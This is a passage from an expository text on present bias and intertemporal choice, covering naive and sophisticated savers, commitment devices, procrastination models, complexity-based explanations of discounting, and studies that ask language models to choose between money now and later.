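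It seems obvious that the sophisticated saver should save more, but in the three-year example she does not. She knows that next year's self will consume two thirds of what she leaves, and her best choice is still to consume 50 and leave 50. Pollak showed that with logarithmic enjoyment, the two kinds of agent always save the same share. Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024), in *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, extend his result to the utility function u(c) = c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of uneven consumption. θ = 1 is the logarithmic case. For the saver with 100 units and β = 0.5, the amounts saved in the first year are:

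| θ | Naive saver | Sophisticated saver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 58.6 | 58.9 |

When θ is low, she does not much mind a lean final year. She would rather spend the money now than leave it to a later self who will divide it badly, so self-knowledge makes her save less. When θ is high, a lean final year is a serious loss, so she saves more to make up for the overspending she foresees. Groneck and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of discounting, θ determines whether self-knowledge raises or lowers saving. The result also holds when investment returns are uncertain, but not when wages are risky or borrowing is limited. A campaign to make people aware of their impatience could therefore lower some people's saving.

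Strotz thought that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn from their parents to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. He used the term "spendthrifts" for those who never learned, and attributed the pay-day sprees of poorer families to this lack of training. He did not test the idea, and the studies he cited on the sprees attributed them to the anxiety that comes with a low and irregular income.

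### The goose that lays golden eggs

In 1968, Phelps and Pollak introduced the quasi-hyperbolic weights 1, βδ, βδ², … to model a society in which each generation cares about its descendants but gives extra weight to its own consumption. Laibson later applied the same weights to a single person, treating the person's self in each period like a separate generation.

Laibson's consumer is sophisticated and keeps her money in a liquid account and an illiquid one. She can spend from the liquid account immediately, but must give one period's notice before selling or borrowing against assets in the illiquid one. Laibson compares the illiquid account to the goose that laid golden eggs, because it pays well over time but yields very little to anyone who wants all its value immediately. In the three-year example, the saver could put 25 units where she can't reach them until the third year. She would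 then have only 25 to spend in the second year, so the original plan of 50, 25 and 25 would hold.

By Laibson's count, more than two thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households owned in 1994 was in illiquid forms such as pensions, houses and land. This is consistent with a demand for commitment, but it is weak evidence because people also buy houses to live in, as Laibson accepts. Tyson suggests that tax-favoured pensions may be incentives that governments and employers designed to influence people, rather than devices people chose to control themselves.

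The model also implies that easier credit can harm the borrower. If next year's self could borrow against the locked 25 units, she would consume 33.3 as before. Laibson considers an economy in which everyone gains this ability. For β = 0.6, the long-run capital stock falls from 3.0 to 2.7 times annual output, and a typical consumer would need a one-time payment of about 9% of a year's output to accept the change. The payment is 1.6% for β = 0.8 and zero for an exponential discounter.

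Laibson thought this might help explain why Americans were saving less. The share of families with a general-purpose credit card rose from 16% in 1970 to 54% in 1989. Personal saving fell from an average of 7.3% of disposable income between 1946 and 1984 to an average of 5.3% over the next ten years. The timing fits, but many other things changed in those decades. His calculation also leaves out emergencies, when quick credit is most useful. And it predicts that people will have nothing left in their liquid accounts after each round of spending, which he admits contradicts many people's experience.

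Angeletos and colleagues later derived a prediction that distinguishes this consumer from an exponential one. She keeps her wealth in illiquid forms, such as a pension, to protect it from splurges, yet is very likely to borrow on her credit cards. She puts money in the pension because she is patient about the long run, but still borrows because she prefers to spend now.

### Four Saturdays

Laibson assumed that people foresee their own overspending. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin compared agents who foresee such lapses with agents who don't, using tasks that a person must do exactly once.

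In their main example, someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units to her. The report brings the same later benefit whenever she writes it, so only the value of the film she misses matters. She has β = ½ and does not otherwise discount, so she gives any loss after today half weight. An agent without present bias would write the report in the first week and lose 3 units.

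The naive agent compares a cost of 3 today with a cost of 5 next week, which she discounts by half to 2.5. She goes to the film, intending to write the report in week two. In week two she compares 5 with half of 8, which is 4, and puts the report off again. In week three she compares 8 with half of 13, which is 6.5, and waits again, so she has to write the report in week four and misses the best film of the month.

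The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. She knows that in week three she would put the report off, because 8 is more than 6.5. If she waited in week two, she would therefore write it in week four, which would seem like a loss of 6.5. Writing it in week two means a loss of 5, so she will write it then. Knowing this, she goes to the film in week one and writes the report one week late.

In the second version, she has a coupon for one film and must choose which to see. The values are the same, but they are now immediate rewards. Without present bias, she would wait for the film worth 13.

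The naive agent skips the first two films because she expects to see the last one, which is worth 6.5 to her in advance. In week three, the film showing that day is worth 8, so she uses the coupon. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would use the coupon in week three if she still had it. That film is worth only 4 to her in advance, so in week two she would take the film worth 5 instead of waiting. In week one, she foresees that choice too, and because the week-two film is worth only 2.5 in advance, she uses the coupon immediately on the film worth 3.

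| Agent | Writes the report | Cost | Uses the coupon | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | Week 1 | 3 | Week 4 | 13 |
| Naive | Week 4 | 13 | Week 3 | 8 |
| Sophisticated | Week 2 | 5 | Week 1 | 3 |

In both versions, the sophisticated agent acts before the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in tasks of this kind she never acts later. She expects less of her future self than the naive agent does, so waiting always looks worse to her. This helps her when she would otherwise put the task off too long, but hurts her when she is already inclined to act too soon.

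Sophistication can even make her act earlier than an agent with no present bias. Suppose she must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will bring a later benefit of 12 if she writes it on Friday, or 18 if she writes it on Saturday or Sunday. Writing it means missing sport worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday or 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best, with a net value of 10. But with β = ½, she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes a worse paper on Friday.

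A slight bias can have large effects. Suppose β = 0.9 and a task's cost grows by 10% a week, with a deadline after 20 weeks. Each week, the naive agent compares a cost of 1 for doing the task now with 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 for doing it next week, so she puts it off until the deadline, when it costs 6.7 times as much. The sophisticated agent delays by a week at most. If a reward grows by 10% a week instead, the naive agent waits 19 weeks and gets 6.1 times the original amount. The sophisticated agent knows that she would take the reward a week before the deadline. She would therefore also take it the week before that, and so on back to the start, so she takes it at once.

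Most people probably fall between the two types. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that alcohol clinics and Christmas clubs would have no customers if everyone were naive, yet people who have repeatedly failed to quit smoking still predict that they will quit tomorrow.

### A planner, a doer and the cost of temptation

In these models, only one self decides at any time, and she always does what she currently prefers, which leaves little room for wanting to spend but holding back. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, also argued that a change of preference alone does not make commitment sensible. A man who prefers fish at three in the afternoon and meat at dinner has no obvious reason to commit to fish in advance. But if he always orders too much when he is hungry and smells the kitchen, he has a reason to order by telephone in the afternoon, because he trusts his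 earlier judgement more.

Their model divides the saver into a planner and a series of doers. Each doer controls spending in one period and cares only about that period. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all her future income and spend everything. The planner cares about every period and has two ways to restrain the doers. She can impose an outside rule, such as an annuity that pays out a fixed amount each year or a ban on borrowing. Or she can let the doer choose, but make the doer feel guilty about spending. Guilt lowers consumption, but the doer also gets less enjoyment from what she consumes. An outside rule avoids that loss, but it is rigid and sometimes expensive.

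Shefrin and Thaler compare this to a bank whose owner hires a loan officer. The owner might decide well by interviewing applicants himself, but an employee who doesn't keep the profits may be careless or favour his friends. The owner therefore has the officer follow a scoring formula, with some discretion over borderline cases. Similarly, many students refuse subsidised loans at 3% that they could put in a savings account at a profit. A person who forbids herself to borrow gives up that gain to keep the rule simple.

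Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, keep a single set of preferences and let them depend on what the saver could have chosen as well as on what she chose. They value a set of options z as

W(z) = max over z of [u(c) + δW(z′) + v(c)] − max over z of v(c)

Here z′ is the set of options that her choice leaves her next period. The term u(c) + δW(z′) is her long-run interest, and v(c) is how strongly she is tempted by consuming c now. The last term is the temptation of the most tempting option available now. It cancels v(c) if she takes that option, and if she takes a less tempting one, restraint lowers her utility by the difference between the two.

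Suppose saving has a long-run value of 10 and no temptation value, while spending has a long-run value of 6 and a temptation value of 3. With both available, she saves, because 10 + 0 is more than 6 + 3. But resisting temptation subtracts 3, so having both options is worth 7 to her. If saving were the only option, she would get the full 10, so she would give up as much as 3 to remove an option she is not going to take. If the temptation value of spending were 5, she would spend, since 6 + 5 is more than 10, and having both options would be worth only 6.

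This saver can also show a preference reversal, even though her preferences never change. When one reward is available now, refusing it takes effort. When both are in the future, neither tempts her today, so she can choose the larger without that effort.

The models make different predictions about a single choice between saving and spending:

| Saver | Would pay to remove spending if she expects to spend | Would pay to remove spending if she expects to save | Would spend less from an account labelled "savings" |
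|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | No | No | No |
| Naive, quasi-hyperbolic | No | No | No |
| Sophisticated, quasi-hyperbolic | Yes | No | No |
| Gul and Pesendorfer's | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shefrin and Thaler's | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exponential saver may well expect to spend, so the first column can apply to her, but she has no wish to prevent the spending. The naive saver never expects to spend against her present wishes. An agent who reverses her choice only because she forecasts later rewards badly would have no use for commitment either.

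The second column gives the clearest test for distinguishing present bias from temptation. Researchers must find people who pay to remove an option, then check that similar people who keep the option do not take it. Even then, someone who thinks she has a one-in-five chance of giving in would also pay something. The third column tests for personal rules. Moving £1,000 to an account with a different name but equally easy access does not change what Gul and Pesendorfer's saver could consume, so she should spend the same amount. Shefrin and Thaler's saver may spend less, because she may have a rule against touching her savings. Shefrin and Thaler cite people who borrowed against their own savings accounts at a higher interest rate than the accounts earned.

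In a recent survey, *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, Shefrin (2025) argues that the evidence favours the two-part model over the game between successive selves. His conclusion calls for some caution because he helped create the two-part model, and the guilt in that model is harder to measure than the β in the game. But the game does require a lot of calculation from the saver, who has to work out every later self's choice to make her own.

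### Accounts that lock

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested the demand for commitment directly in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client chose. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so an exponential discounter had no reason to want it.

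Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed less patience over immediate choices than over distant ones were more likely to open one, as the theory of the sophisticated saver predicts. After a year, average balances at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more among those assigned to receive the offer than in the control group. This comparison includes people who turned the account down, so the difference doesn't just reflect the kind of people who accepted. However, it covers only balances at this bank, and some of the money might otherwise have been saved elsewhere.

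A saver who foresees only part of her bias may choose a commitment that is too weak. Suppose spending 10 will cost her 15 a year later. If β = 0.5, she will value the later 15 at 7.5 when she decides whether to spend, so an immediate penalty must be more than 2.5 to stop her. If she believes β is 0.6, she expects to value the 15 at 9, so a penalty of 1.5 seems enough. She accepts that penalty, but then spends the 10 anyway and has to pay it.

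Anett John found results consistent with this in *When Commitment Fails* (2020). She offered low-income clients of another Philippine bank an account that required regular instalments and let them choose their own penalty for missing payments. The offer increased average saving substantially, but 55% of those who opened the account defaulted and paid the penalty. Being partly aware of their self-control problems may have left these clients worse off than being unaware of them, since a fully naive client would not have signed up.

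### Promising to save later

Strotz noticed that people who resolve to spend less usually plan to start next month. The United States Army offered volunteers leave that began on the day they enlisted. Strotz interpreted this as a way to attract men who wanted the discipline of the army, but not immediately.

*Save More Tomorrow* (2004), by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, describes a pension plan they based on the same observation. Employees agree in advance to save a larger share of their pay after each future rise, so joining does not reduce their current pay. They can leave at any time. In the first trial, at a manufacturing company, an adviser offered the plan to employees who were unwilling to raise their contributions immediately. Of these, 78% joined, and 80% of those were still in the plan after the fourth pay rise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay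 in 40 months.

The plan can work for naive savers as well as sophisticated ones. A naive saver readily agrees because the sacrifice is in the future, and when the future arrives she may keep putting off the form that would let her leave, just as she had put off saving. But Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the plan at random. Those who joined had already met an adviser and agreed to save more, and the figures do not show how much they would have saved otherwise or what happened to the money when they left the company.

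The second omission mattered. Many American employers now enrol staff in a pension plan automatically, and some also raise contributions each year unless the employee objects. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues re-estimated the effect of both policies using nine company plans. They accounted for employees who opt out of the increases, leave before they have earned the employer's full contribution, or withdraw their savings when they change jobs. In the long run, automatic enrolment raised saving by 0.6% of income and automatic increases by a further 0.3%.

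These estimates do not contradict the first trial, which followed only volunteers who had seen an adviser, rather than everyone whose employer had changed the default. They suggest that inertia is a weak form of commitment over a working life, because it keeps money in the plan only until something prompts a new decision. A change of job can prompt one, and the offer of a cheque makes it tempting to withdraw the money.

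### Who wants commitment

If many people are sophisticated and present-biased, firms should be able to sell them commitment, yet few products offer only that. Laibson (2018), a lecture whose topics include this "commitment puzzle", suggests that naive people may still end up with commitment if they choose from experience instead of forecasting their own behaviour. One example is factory work, in which employees let an employer control their pace and hours in return for a wage. A worker might prefer a strict factory because she has earned more there, without ever asking why. Some of the pigeons that chose to give up an option may have learned the same way.

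People may also accept a commitment without needing one. Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and colleagues studied 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered contracts under which members would lose money for going too rarely. Many accepted, and the contracts increased attendance. But they also offered contracts that penalised members for going too often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

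No single bias explains why a member would want both contracts. The members may have found the offers hard to value, or felt that they ought to say yes to a researcher. Acceptance also had little connection with separate measures of how present-biased members were, or how present-biased they believed they were. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell, whereas the theory of the sophisticated saver predicts that it would rise. The researchers estimated that a simple payment for each visit could have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

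## Money now or later: preference or error of calculation?

The questions economists use to measure impatience may be as hard to answer as the gym members' contracts were to value. In a typical one, a person chooses between $40 today and $50 in a year. The researcher lowers the immediate sum to $38, then $36 and so on, until the person prefers to wait. If she would take $36 today but would wait rather than take $34, the delayed $50 is worth about $35 to her today. That is 70% of $50, so her implied annual discount is 30%.

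To compare answers across delays, researchers convert each one to an annual figure. If x₁ now is worth the same to her as x₂ after m months, her implied annual discount is

1 − (x₁/x₂)^(12/m)

Suppose someone values $50 in one month at $45 today, and $50 in seven years at $20 today. The implied annual discount is 72% over the month but 12% over the seven years. An exponential discounter would have the same annual discount at every delay. People's answers usually imply a lower annual discount at longer delays, and for decades most economists attributed this pattern to people's preferences about time.

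She might give such answers without having those preferences. She may not foresee how much the later reward will benefit her. Or she may be unable to work out what $50 in seven years is worth to her, and settle for a rough guess.

### A patient agent with blurred forecasts

Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, begin with an agent who cares equally about every date but sees later rewards less clearly. She wants to know u, the enjoyment a reward will bring t periods from now. When she imagines it, she forms an impression

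s = u + ε

where ε is a normally distributed error. Her impressions are right on average, but the variance of the error is nt, so it grows in proportion to the delay. She also has a prior belief about how good rewards of this kind usually are, with mean μ and variance v.

Bayes' rule tells her to weight each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. The weight on her impression is therefore

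D(t) = (1/nt) ÷ (1/nt + 1/v) = v/(v + nt) = 1/(1 + αt), where α = n/v

and her best estimate is μ + D(t)(s − μ). Since the errors average out, her average estimate of a reward worth u is

μ + D(t)(u − μ)

If μ is zero, this is D(t)u, so she chooses as if she were multiplying each reward by Mazur's hyperbolic weight, with α in place of k. Gabaix and Laibson call this as-if discounting, behaviour that looks like discounting but comes from poor foresight of later rewards. They prove that an economist who knew the true value of every reward and fitted a discount function to her choices would recover D(t), even though the agent has no time preference.

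With α = 0.1 and a prior mean of 1, her average forecasts for three events are:

| Periods away | D(t) | Event worth 3 | Event worth 0.5 | Event worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.50 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

When the reward worth 3 is ten periods away, she forecasts its value as only 2, as if she had discounted it by a third. But she overestimates the dull event worth 0.5, and she expects the harmful one to be pleasant when it is more than ten periods away. A true discounter would shrink the values of all three towards zero. Her forecasting errors therefore resemble ordinary impatience only when the prior mean is close to zero or the reward is well above it. Gabaix and Laibson argue that the mean will often be near zero, because good and bad events are both common and people may judge an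 event against whatever else they could be doing.

Their example of a driver shows how an observer could misread such an agent. She can swerve and lose 2, or drive on and hit a pothole that will do damage worth 4. Potholes typically do damage of about 1, with a variance of 1, and at this distance the error in her impression of the damage has a variance of 9. She gives that impression a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so on average she expects damage of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Since this is less than 2, she drives on and loses 4. She made the best choice she could with what she could see, but someone watching might conclude that she cared little about damage a few seconds away.

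The exact hyperbola requires the variance to grow in proportion to the delay, but her as-if discount rate also falls with delay if the variance grows more slowly. She would look like an exponential discounter only if the variance grew exponentially, which Gabaix and Laibson consider implausible.

### Reversals without a wish for commitment

This agent can also reverse her preferences. Suppose the woman choosing between a short November trip worth 100 and a longer December trip worth 115 has no time preference, a prior mean of zero and an α of 0.2 a month. Her average forecasts then equal the hyperbolic values in the first section. In January she is slightly more likely to plan on the December trip. In November she will more often take the November trip, because she sees its value clearly while her forecast of the December trip is still slightly noisy.

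A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would want to make the December booking binding. The woman with blurred forecasts would not, because she will see both trips more clearly in November than she does in January, so she expects to choose better then. An outsider who knew that the December trip was worth 115 could help her by holding her to her plan, but in January she cannot tell that this is one of the cases where her later choice will be worse.

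On Gabaix and Laibson's account, people should also become more patient as they gain experience or spend longer thinking, because anything that sharpens a forecast lowers α. A simple taste for the present gives no reason to expect this. If experience halves the variance of a person's forecasting errors, α falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the weight on a reward ten periods away rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Her patience should also vary by subject, since she will forecast some things better than others.

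They cite several findings that fit. People procrastinate less on tasks they have done before. People's measured discount rates in one area of life are only weakly related to their rates in another. In an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, participants divided work between the present and a later date, and those who first had an hour to think chose more patiently. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how much their state pension would rise if they claimed it later, their employment rate was four percentage points higher a year afterwards.

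Several of these findings have other explanations. An hour's delay may let a temptation pass as well as improve a forecast, and the older workers may have learned a fact about pension rules without picturing retirement any more clearly. Poor foresight alone also cannot explain why some of the Philippine bank clients accepted an account that locked up their savings. Gabaix and Laibson allow for this by treating present bias as a separate cause that may operate alongside poor foresight.

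Questions about money are an awkward test of this account because the researcher tells the woman exactly how many dollars she will get, whereas she may not know how much she will enjoy a trip. If she still makes mistakes, they may come more from trouble combining the sum and the delay into a single value than from imagining the reward badly.

### The same sums without the delay

In *Complexity and Time* (2024), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested this by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. In their ordinary task, a participant might value $50 in 12 months. In the matched task, she valued $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4% each time, which the researchers would pay immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $30.60. Because the payment is immediate, neither impatience nor doubt about being paid later can justify a different answer, so any other answer is a mistake that could lose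 her money.

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person answered 18 lists of questions in both tasks, in random order. The shrinking task used one step of shrinking for each month of delay in the delay task, where delays ran up to seven years. The delayed sums were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants to assume payment was certain. In the shrinking task, choices could affect a real bonus. For the main comparison, the researchers used only the task each person did first, which was the delay task for 254 people and the shrinking task for 246.

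The two groups produced almost the same curve. In the shrinking task, people undervalued sums after a few steps and overvalued them after many. The implied annual discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year in the delay task and by 4.8 points for each extra 12 steps in the shrinking task. The decline was therefore 86% as steep in the shrinking task, which involved no delay.

Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the shrinking task and estimated β at 0.85. Every payment in the task was immediate, yet in an ordinary experiment economists would take this estimate as strong evidence of present bias. They estimated δ at 0.96, the value they had built into the task, so the errors showed up almost entirely in β.

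The same people also tended to give similar answers in both tasks, with a correlation of 0.34 after allowing for differences between the questions. That leaves most of the variation unexplained, but answers to these questions are not very stable. Enke and colleagues cite earlier research in which people answered identical delay questions several months apart, and the correlation between their earlier and later answers was about as high.

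The matched task does not prove that people discount a delayed sum step by step. Someone may judge a seven-year wait by a rough feeling, without any arithmetic, and the two curves could then look alike for different reasons. Part of the correlation could also come from a habit such as switching near the middle of every list.

If difficulty causes the pattern, making the questions harder should strengthen it. The researchers tested this with another 302 people. For 153 of them, they wrote each sum of money as a calculation, so that $40 became (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12. For the other 149, they did the same with the dates. Everyone had 25 seconds to answer. These participants were more impatient over short delays than people who saw the plain versions, and their impatience fell more steeply as the delay grew. When a list appeared twice, they gave different answers 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.4%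 in the earlier group. Because the researchers always combined the calculations with the time limit, the experiment does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of haste.

### How sure people are of their own answers

People often have some idea of how unreliable their answers are. To measure this, Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, reminded each participant of the range in which she had switched and asked how certain she was that her valuation fell within it. For example, if her choices implied that $50 in a year was worth between $34 and $36 now, they asked how certain she was that she valued it in that range. Cognitive uncertainty is 100% minus her stated certainty. It includes doubt about her preferences as well as her arithmetic.

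In one study, 645 people chose from 12 lists of hypothetical sums, and another 500 chose from 12 lists of food-delivery vouchers. Some of the second group received a voucher they had chosen. Each voucher was valid for one week, which could be up to a year away, but it appeared in the participant's account within hours, so participants had little reason to trust later vouchers less. Participants expressed some uncertainty in about three quarters of the decisions about money and four fifths of those about vouchers.

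Enke and Graeber suggest that an unsure person mixes the value she has worked out with a default that does not depend on the delay. Her average answer is

λa* + (1 − λ)d

where a* is the value that her true preferences imply, d is the default, and λ is smaller the less reliable her reasoning is. For example, suppose she discounts exponentially at 4% a month. She gives her own calculation a weight of 0.8 and otherwise falls back on half the sum on offer. Her answers for $100 are:

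| Delay | Value implied by her preferences | Her answer | Implied annual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $96.00 | $86.80 | 82% |
| 1 year | $61.30 | $59.00 | 41% |
| 7 years | $3.20 | $12.60 | 26% |

Her true discount is 39% a year at every delay, yet she looks very impatient over a month and fairly patient over seven years. This differs from Gabaix and Laibson's prediction. When the prior mean in their model is zero, a noisier forecast lowers the value of a good reward at every delay, so it can never make anyone look more patient.

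The answers about money fitted Enke and Graeber's version. Unsure participants valued delayed sums less than sure participants did at short delays but more at long delays, with the switch at about one year. Each extra year of delay lowered the value of the later payment by about 8 percentage points among people with no uncertainty, but by less than 3 points among those with an uncertainty of 50%. The pattern was much the same when the earlier payment was a month away, so an extra weight on the present cannot be the whole explanation.

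Uncertain people also contradicted themselves more when the researchers split a delay in two. The woman in the table values $100 in a year at $59.00 today. If she first works out what the $100 would be worth in six months, and then what that amount is worth today, she multiplies by 0.726 twice and gets $52.70. She discounts more over the same year because she does it in two steps. An agent with a fixed weight for each date could not do this, whether her discount function was exponential, hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic, and Gabaix and Laibson's model does not predict it either.

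A person who takes the earlier money because she likes having it sooner has no particular reason to ask whether she has made a mistake. But when Enke and Graeber showed participants the advice of professional economists, those with some uncertainty about their answers were twice as likely as the others to change them to follow the advice.

Stated uncertainty has weaknesses as a measure. It correlated only weakly (about 0.17) with how much people's answers varied when a question was repeated. People who were unsure about delays also tended to be unsure about gambles, with a correlation of 0.62 in the money study, so some may just be modest about all their answers. But modesty cannot fully explain the link with delay, because the link also appeared when Enke and colleagues compared more and less certain answers from the same person.

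Enke and colleagues estimate that mistakes cause at least 90% of the fall in impatience over longer delays. They compared decisions that showed no doubt or inconsistency with decisions that showed either, and found that the fall was only a tenth as large in the first group. The estimate assumes that the two groups of decisions would otherwise have been alike. The 86% from the shrinking task does not depend on that assumption and came from different people. The evidence on uncertainty is less independent than it looks, because the two papers report the same sample sizes and average uncertainty and appear to analyse the same answers.

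People's choices between money now and money later predict other behavior, including how much they save and how long they stay in education. This may be because the choices reflect skill at calculation rather than patience. Someone who is good at working out what a delayed sum is worth may give steadier answers in an experiment and also manage her savings better.

### The cost of caring about the future

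In the models so far, the agent's errors do not depend on how much is at stake. Samuel Gershman and Rahul Bhui, in *Rationally Inattentive Intertemporal Choice* (2020), propose that people picture a future reward more accurately when more depends on it. This would explain why people usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones (the magnitude effect). Gershman and Bhui's experiments confirmed the prediction, according to Gabaix and Laibson, in whose model α would fall as the stakes rise.

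Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, derive the same effect for an agent who knows exactly how good the later reward will be, but has to make an effort to care about it. She imagines herself in the position of her later self, and the harder she tries, the more weight she gives to that self's enjoyment. Her discount function is the set of weights D(t) that maximises

Σ [D(t)u(xₜ) − φₜ(D(t))]

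where u(xₜ) is the enjoyment at date t and φₜ(D) is the mental cost of giving that date a weight of D. She then compares her options by their weighted enjoyment.

Suppose that giving a later reward of u a weight of D takes effort equivalent to 200D² units of reward, whatever the date. She chooses the D that maximizes uD − 200D², which is u/400. A later reward of 50 gets a weight of 0.125 and is worth 6.25 to her now, while a later reward of 100 gets a weight of 0.25 and is worth 25. She will therefore take 10 now over 50 later but refuse 20 now to get 100 later, although the later reward is five times the immediate one in both cases.

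Noor and Takeoka then limit the total effort she can make. If the limit is 32 units, a single future reward can have a weight of at most 0.4, because 200 × 0.4² = 32. Offered 100 now or 300 in two periods, she waits, since 0.4 × 300 = 120. Her choice changes if she will also get 200 in one period whichever option she chooses. If she waits, she has to divide her effort between two future rewards, and her best total is 144, with weights of about 0.22 on the 200 and 0.33 on the 300. If she takes the 100 now, she can put all her effort into the 200, for a total of 100 + 0.4 × 200 = 180, so she takes the 100.

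In the discounted-utility model, a reward that comes with both options cannot affect the choice between them, so an experiment could test for this pattern. The limit might also explain why people tend to become more patient with age, because an older person has fewer future years to divide her effort among.

It is hard to say whether this agent's impatience is a preference or a mistake. She knows what the later reward is worth and has chosen how much weight to give it. But that weight depends on what else she has to think about, and making the future easier to picture would change it. Noor and Takeoka cite experiments in which people saved more after seeing a computer-generated image of their older selves.

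### What the errors leave unexplained

Complexity explains why people respond too little to the length of a delay, but not why they might treat today differently from every other day. To test for that, researchers offer two choices with equally long delays, one starting now and one starting later. For example, the first might be between today and six months from now, and the second between six and twelve months from now. The two intervals are equally hard to evaluate, so the woman in the table would give the same answer to both, while a present-biased person would be more patient in the second case.

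Participants in the delay task were slightly more patient when both payments moved into the future. Their implied annual discount fell by 4.2 percentage points. It fell by 3.1 and 4.1 points in the separate studies of money and vouchers, respectively, but rose by 3.8 points in the shrinking task. The shift was no larger among participants who were unsure of their answers or when the questions were more complicated. Enke and colleagues conclude that this remaining present bias is genuine, but much smaller than the shape of the discount curve would suggest.

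This result is evidence against blurred forecasts as the cause of the shift, at least for money. As Enke and Graeber point out, Gabaix and Laibson's model predicts this shift because moving both rewards into the future blurs the earlier one more in proportion. People with noisier forecasts should therefore shift more. The result is less of a problem for Gabaix and Laibson's account of trips and potholes, where the agent really does not know how good or bad the later event will be.

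Choices about money may also be a poor way to measure how strongly someone prefers the present. Someone who can save or borrow doesn't have to spend money when she receives it, as in the $5,000 example in the first section. If she takes $40 today and puts it in the bank, she has not chosen to enjoy anything sooner. Tedious work is different, because she has to endure it on the day she does it.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger found present bias in decisions about effort but little in decisions about money. If difficult arithmetic caused all apparent present bias, it should also distort choices about money. The size of the bias for money also depends on how researchers measure it. According to a review that Enke and colleagues cite, experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates often give a β close to 1, while lists of choices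 tend to give lower values.

Enke and colleagues reply that choices about effort may also involve errors of calculation, since deciding how much work to do today takes at least as much weighing up as deciding between two sums. In the experiment on effort, an hour's thought made people more patient, so some of their impatience may have been error too. A matched effort task with the same quantities but no delay would help to settle this, but Enke and colleagues tested only money.

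### Putting the questions to language models

Researchers have recently put the same questions to language models, computer programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of human writing. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The models' discount rates (k) were below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people.

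This apparent patience did not carry over to another kind of question. The researchers offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions added a deadline of one to five years. In those versions, only the earlier sum could arrive in time, but the model picked the later one about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the options, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference. Several of the most capable models tested chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

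Wording can also change the discount rate, k. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports results from seven models that were all patient at first. A sentence about being under pressure raised k 2.8-fold when it came at the start of a new conversation, mostly because of four of the models. When the same sentence came after a model had already answered, k was 12.6 times as high as in the first set of answers. The paper attributes this extra effect to models treating a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

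Changing the program's internal workings can move the answers even further. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Mráz and Shenk, 2026) compared a larger model's internal activity when it processed short-term and long-term answers, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. Without the change, the later sum had to be, on average, about 2.7 times the immediate one before the model recommended waiting. At the strongest settings, this rose to 8.3 times in one direction and fell to 1.1 times in the other. Random changes of the same size had smaller effects with no consistent direction. Mráz and Shenk caution that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent, so they may have changed more than the model's treatment of time.

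*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested models on rational choice and found that those that generated a chain of reasoning before answering gave more consistent answers. But even these models accounted only partly for money losing value over time.

In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a user asks a model how it reached its answer to a delay question. The model replies that it has no use for money and estimated where a typical person would switch from one payment to the other, citing research on hyperbolic discounting. That explanation is also generated text, so it is weak evidence of how the model produced the answer. Still, a model trained on human writing, including research papers about these experiments, could reproduce a human discount curve without discounting anything. The answers are better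 evidence of what advice a user would get by asking in those words than of whether the model discounts.

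## How present wants distort forecasts: shopping while hungry

A forecast can be imprecise because the reward is far away, as in the last section, but it can also go wrong because of how the forecaster feels while she makes it. Someone who shops for the week while hungry tends to buy food she will not want later, even though she has been hungry and full thousands of times and knows her appetite will change after dinner.

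### Snacks for next week

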